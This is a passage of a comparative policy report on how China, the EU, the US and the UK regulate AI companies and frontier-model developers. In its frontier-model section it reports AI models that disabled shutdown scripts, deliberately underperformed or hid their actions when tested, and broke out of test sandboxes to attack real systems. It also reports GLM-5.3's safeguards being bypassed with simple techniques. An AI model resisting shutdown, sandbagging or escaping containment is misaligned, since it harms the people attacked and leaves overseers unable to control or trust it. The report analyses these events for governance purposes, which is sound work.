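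The state has since tied its own goals to these companies. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Regulators will struggle to reach that target if they suspend the most popular products. The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI* reports Zhang's argument that China takes a fairly lax approach to AI to give its companies an advantage over foreign ones. The softened Generative AI Measures fit that argument in their rules on accuracy and research, but not in their rules on political content.

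The state has also kept its power to intervene. In 2026 it began a study of the food delivery market, ran a campaign against AI misuse and vetoed Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. It has been most lenient where strictness would slow Chinese AI companies, and strict where it fears losing control of speech or technology.

### Western retreats

| Date | Step back | Reasons given |
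|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a safety bill for the most expensive AI models | The bill judged models by size and cost, not by how risky their use was |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump orders federal agencies to challenge state AI laws | Fifty sets of rules burden companies and weaken the US lead |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the AI Act's high-risk duties, from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | Technical standards were not ready; companies needed simpler rules |

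California's bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. Newsom vetoed the bill, saying it could create a "false sense of security" because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. That technical objection was reasonable, but he opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests that he was also thinking about the industry. California adopted a narrower law a year later.

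The US federal government has found it harder to ease the states' AI rules than its own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Trump's December order set up a task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies still have to obey state laws until Congress or a court intervenes.

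The EU's delay of parts of the AI Act did the most damage to its own credibility. In July 2025, when more than 40 European executives asked for a two-year pause, a Commission spokesperson ruled one out. In November the Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months for stand-alone high-risk systems and up to a year for AI built into regulated products. The missing standards were a real problem, since companies cannot easily prove compliance without them. But companies that had prepared on time had already spent money that their slower competitors had not.

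These retreats are easier to interpret than China's. Newsom published his reasons, the senators' votes are on record, and the EU set new dates. Chinese executives had to infer the change from who attended a meeting, and they cannot tell when it might end.

### How a company reads the easing

A company deciding whether to obey a rule compares the cost of obeying with the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Suppose a rule on delivery times costs a platform 1 billion yuan a year, and breaking it risks a penalty of 10 billion. Obeying pays only if the platform thinks the chance of punishment is above 10%. If a friendlier government lowers that estimate from 20% to 5%, the expected penalty falls from 2 billion yuan to 500 million, and the platform can expect to save money by breaking the rule, although the law has not changed. At 5%, the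 penalty would have to exceed 20 billion yuan for obeying to pay again.

A state that wants national champions lowers this estimate because it bears part of any penalty it imposes on them. Suspending Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, would set back the government's own adoption target. Company managers know this, and they can make punishment more harmful to the state by making their companies more useful to it, for example by investing in chips or releasing a model that the government wants to show the world.

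Companies would be unwise to assume that the Chinese state has become lenient about everything. A careful manager would check, for each duty, whether regulators have since 2023 punished a company of similar size for breaking it. On that record, the manager would have good reason to worry about missing filings and banned content, but much less about delivery riders' deadlines. In Europe, the same manager would note that the duties for high-risk AI systems have already been delayed once, and might put off spending on the December 2027 deadline until the standards are published.

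In Zhang's cycle, the state could turn harsh again with little warning, which gives Chinese companies a reason for caution that European ones lack. But Rong and colleagues blame the same kind of uncertainty for the missing early-stage investment. Alibaba could survive two bad years, but a start-up cannot launch if it fails to raise its first round. Unpredictability may therefore restrain the giants but also harm their future competitors.

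A government can lose less credibility when it eases controls if it ties relief to a measured result. China could have promised to end its campaign on delivery algorithms once the minutes allowed per kilometre had stayed above a published level for a year, with inspectors continuing to collect the data afterwards. The EU could have postponed fines for high-risk systems but kept the original date for registering them, so regulators would at least know which systems companies were already selling.

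## Constraining the developers of the most capable models

The controls in the earlier sections apply once a company offers something to other people, such as a loan, a feed or a chatbot, but a very capable AI model can do harm before then. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Both cases began in the developers' own tests, which a regulator that only approves services has no reason to examine.

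### What China's binding rules leave out

If a company in Beijing trains a powerful model, lets its engineers use it for six months, and then publishes the weights, China's binding rules apply at only a few points in that process.

If the model will serve the public, the Generative AI Measures require the company to train it on lawful data that respects copyright and privacy. No published rule requires the company to tell the CAC when it starts a large training run, or to test the model for dangerous abilities during training. The Measures exclude AI that the public can't access, so they don't cover the six months of internal use. The ethics review rules of March 2026 cover research, but they rely mainly on committees inside the organisations that do it.

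The CAC assigns filing numbers to services offered in China, so a company that uploads its model weights to a foreign site and runs no chatbot at home may have nothing to file. It may have to register the export with the commerce ministry, but the registration rule does not explicitly allow the ministry to refuse.

Most large developers also run a chatbot in China, and the CAC could hold up a company's next filing if it disliked what the company had published. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government can certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means". If so, officials have allowed the release of the strongest Chinese models because they judged the risk acceptable.

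### Framework 3.0 and loss of control

China's most detailed official text on the dangers of advanced AI, version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, is voluntary. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, drafted it under the CAC's guidance and published it on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

Several passages in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) concern developers more than services. In the preface, the committee describes signs that AI is speeding up its own improvement, and calls for vigilance about whether humans will still be able to predict and control it. One of the five governing principles is to prevent loss of control and keep AI under human control at all times. A boxed passage lists behaviour that the industry has reported:

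- models that changed or disabled a shutdown script so that they could carry on with a task;
- models that noticed they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done;
- models that broke out of an isolated test to improve their scores and intruded into real systems outside.

The last item probably refers to the American incidents that summer. The committee observes that users may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards on open-weight models, and that the developer can't repair every copy after release. It also criticises closed models because their safety rules are hard for outsiders to audit.

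In an interview with the state broadcaster, reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), law professor Wen Yuheng expected regulators to use the framework as a yardstick even though it is not binding. TC260's safety standard for chatbots is also formally a recommendation, but companies follow it because they need a filing number. Developers face no similar requirement to follow the framework's advice, so a laboratory that ignores it and runs careless tests does not lose a licence or a filing number.

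Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a technical centre under the CAC's Party office, has admitted that China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Another expert described plans to combine company self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. The algorithm register was weak because officials relied on companies' own descriptions, so the spot checks would matter most.

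Concern in China about losing control of AI has risen quickly. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Carnegie, 2025) reports growing worry about it in a new standards roadmap. But *AI Safety in China #24*, from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, reports that a major state-affiliated think tank still ranked loss of control over human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The newsletter's issue of 10 September 2026 then led with the news that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks.

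Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that countries should improve their measures against loss of control, and repeated in Washington in September that humans must keep control of AI. That same month, China's foreign ministry dismissed American proposals to slow down development as "fearmongering" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). The two positions are compatible if officials think they can manage the risk without delaying Chinese companies. So far, officials have not turned either position into a duty for developers.

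### Open weights

China lets developers publish model weights even though no one can recall the files. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) attributes this mainly to China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Open release lets developers around the world improve Chinese models and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to them. It also helps security in one respect, because a ministry or bank that holds the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut it off.

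Chinese scholars have proposed limits. At a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court held in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels:

1. Developers of basic, general-purpose open technology would file it with regulators.
2. Developers of frontier technology would face real export controls and a security assessment.
3. Developers would in principle not publish core technology that bears on national security, or would open it only within strict limits.

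Huang Li, in a paper that Cheung and Wang cite, proposes a negative list barring companies from publishing model weights that could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find security flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, the last condition would already cover the best general models, since almost any strong coding model can find software flaws. A workable list would need a threshold, such as the share of known flaws that a model can exploit unaided.

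The commerce ministry's October draft on exports borrowed the idea of grades but gave open releases an automatic licence. Most models in Chen's middle level would therefore be treated more like those in his lowest. The ban on exporting malicious-code technology and models trained on core state data partly matches his strictest level.

Webster gives several reasons why officials have not gone further. They control the domestic internet tightly, so a dissident with a downloaded model can't reach many people unnoticed. A hacker needs skill and computing power as well as a model. Because the best Chinese open models are roughly six months behind the leading American ones, Americans should encounter new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to react.

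That last argument has a gap, because Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview, its strongest hacking model in the spring of 2026, only to organisations it trusted. If nothing terrible happened under those conditions, officials in Beijing learned little about what would happen once anyone could download a similar model and remove its safeguards.

### Staged releases

The first test came on 14 August, when the Chinese developer Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, the company explained that the model had become better at finding security holes than planned. It scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into attacks, up from 24.4 for the previous version. At first, only trusted partners could use it. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos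 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

ifeng's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Z.ai spent two more weeks on security assessment and published the weights on 28 August. That was seven weeks before the export announcement, although EconoTimes had suggested that the release came just after it. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the company, working with two universities and several Chinese security firms, had used the model to find 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. Two weeks is a short time to repair that many flaws, since security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a single flaw before they publish it.

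The delay did not produce strong safeguards either. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in the result, but TC260 itself acknowledges in its framework that users can remove an open model's safeguards. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to sell access to the model, so this requirement does not address criminal use.

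Moonshot tried a different method with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, when it left cyberattack material out of the training data. Users can't remove this safeguard, because the model never learned the material. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

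No regulator is publicly known to have ordered either company to act. Officials may have applied pressure in private, as they often do in China, and the commerce ministry was already discussing limits on advanced models with Zhipu in July. But if the practice is voluntary, either company could drop it the next time a rival is about to release a model first.

### Scholars' draft laws

A general AI law could make these practices legally required, but China has not enacted one. The best-known draft, the Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, came from a research project at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led by Zhou Hui. Cheung and Wang note that neither the legislature nor the State Council asked for it, and that its full title has always included the words "expert draft for suggestions". Concordia reports that scholars were still circulating expert drafts in October 2026. These drafts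 have no legal force, but they show which ideas lawyers find respectable, and some of their authors advise the government.

### The EU's duties on models

The EU's AI Act regulates AI models as well as the services built on them. Since August 2025, the developer of any general-purpose model sold or given away in the EU has had to document it, give information about it to companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties.

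Much heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the limit in China's export draft. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Open models are not exempt from these duties. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which commits them to write a safety and security framework before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

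The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a date unaffected by the postponement of the high-risk rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have become the first test of these powers. The AI Office sent both companies requests for information in October. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January, but a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies.

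The companies have a serious legal defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument would be easier to make if the model was already on sale in Europe when it escaped, since the developer's duty to manage its risks would then have begun. OpenAI's disclosure also came in July, when the duties applied but the power to fine did not. If the Commission loses on the exemption, the EU, much like China, will have no authority over what a model does inside the laboratory.

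### American states and the Pentagon

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. China's Generative AI Measures do not cover internal use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require incident reports within 72 hours.

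Both states rely on each company to write the rules it must follow. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats California's definition of one catastrophic risk almost word for word, as conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The law has evidently changed what the company writes. It is harder to establish how much the company has bound itself to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines this for 12 companies, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A vague framework is easy to obey. California can fine a company that breaks the law, but it can't test a model or stop its release.

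The federal government tests American models only if their developers agree. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models that companies submit and foreign models that it can download. It published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, three weeks after the weights came out. The export order against Anthropic in June is the only case in which the federal government has used the law to keep a frontier model from users because it considered the model dangerous.

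The US government has also used the law to punish a developer for limiting what the state could do with its model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

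The courts have disagreed about the designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by 2–1. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The ruling still stood in mid-November, and Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

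The government's argument has some force, since an army can't base its plans on software that its supplier may restrict during an operation. But the government could have met that concern by buying from another supplier. A designation goes further, because it also discourages defence contractors from using the company's products. Other developers have now seen that they can lose more than one contract if a safety limit obstructs the government.

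### Britain's testers

In 2023 Britain set up the world's first government institute for testing advanced AI, now called the AI Security Institute. Developers give it access to their models by agreement. No statute requires them to do so, or to fix any problems it finds.

Open weights reduce this dependence, because testers can download the model. American and British government testers examined Kimi K3 in 2026 and rated recent leading Chinese models well behind the top American ones at offensive hacking. They also found that K3's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development", as Webster quotes them. Anyone could already download the weights by then, so the testers could warn users but could not keep the model off the market.

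The British government has put international agreement first. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and promised to pursue this through Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. He indicated that an AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September, should come after international principles, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

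### One dangerous model under four governments

A developer has finished a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software with little human help. It plans to release the model next month.

| | China | EU | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the developer must tell | The CAC, if it will offer a chatbot to the public; the commerce ministry, if it exports listed technology | The Commission, if training passed 10^25 operations | California, about serious incidents and risks from internal use; the public, in a report at release | Nobody |
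| Who can test the model | Provincial offices and the CAC, through test accounts for a chatbot | The AI Office, with legal power to demand access | CAISI, by agreement | AI Security Institute, by agreement |
| Who can stop the release | The CAC, for a chatbot; no clear rule for weights | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model already on the market | No state authority; the Commerce Department, through export law | Nobody under an AI statute |
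| Who has stopped one | The CAC holds back chatbots until they pass; no public case over hacking ability | The Commission never has; Italy halted chatbots over personal data | The Commerce Department, for 18 days in June 2026 | Nobody |

How a model is released greatly affects what governments can do. If the developer offers it only through its own website, all four governments can still achieve something after release, because the company can switch off access. The EU's powers suit this case well. If the developer publishes the weights, a government has to act beforehand. Only China routinely makes companies wait for officials before launch, and it applies that procedure to chatbots.

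China's filing process might miss the danger even for a chatbot, since the national standard has no explicit test for help with hacking. To check, an official would need skilled staff, a set of vulnerable software and several days of computing time. The British and American institutes have that kind of expertise, but they can't order a company to wait for them.

In the cases so far, companies themselves decided to restrict or delay their models. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks. The American order in June came after Anthropic had released the models.

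### Is China stricter, or does it only censor?

The best evidence that China is stricter than Western governments is its testing of chatbots before launch, which none of them requires. Its rules on AI companions also made large companies give up services that millions of people used. Chinese officials face few obstacles from courts or legislators.

All of that concerns services for people in China. For the developer in the example, EU law already requires simulated attacks on the model and a plan to reduce the risks, and California requires a report on the risks of internal use. China has no binding equivalent of either, so its rules for developers of the strongest models are, at least on paper, looser than Europe's.

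The chatbot standard's emphasis on political content supports the view that China only censors. So does a finding, cited by Concordia, from a state-affiliated think tank that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. A regulator that screened models as carefully for hacking as for politics would probably have prevented this.

The claim is wrong as a description of Chinese AI policy in general. The bans on virtual partners for minors, the labels on synthetic media and the limits on riders' hours have little to do with political speech. AI Safety in China reports that TC260 has also published a 90-page report on AI agents, which identifies 11 security threats, including data leaks and the unauthorised use of tools. The claim is much closer to the truth for the most capable models. Binding tests for these models concentrate on what a model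 says, while official concern about what it can do is still confined to guidance, speeches and drafts.

China could narrow that gap without a new law. TC260 could add questions about hacking and weapons to the chatbot standard, with a separate pass mark. The CAC, whose provincial offices already receive test accounts, could refuse a filing number to any developer that had published a failing model.
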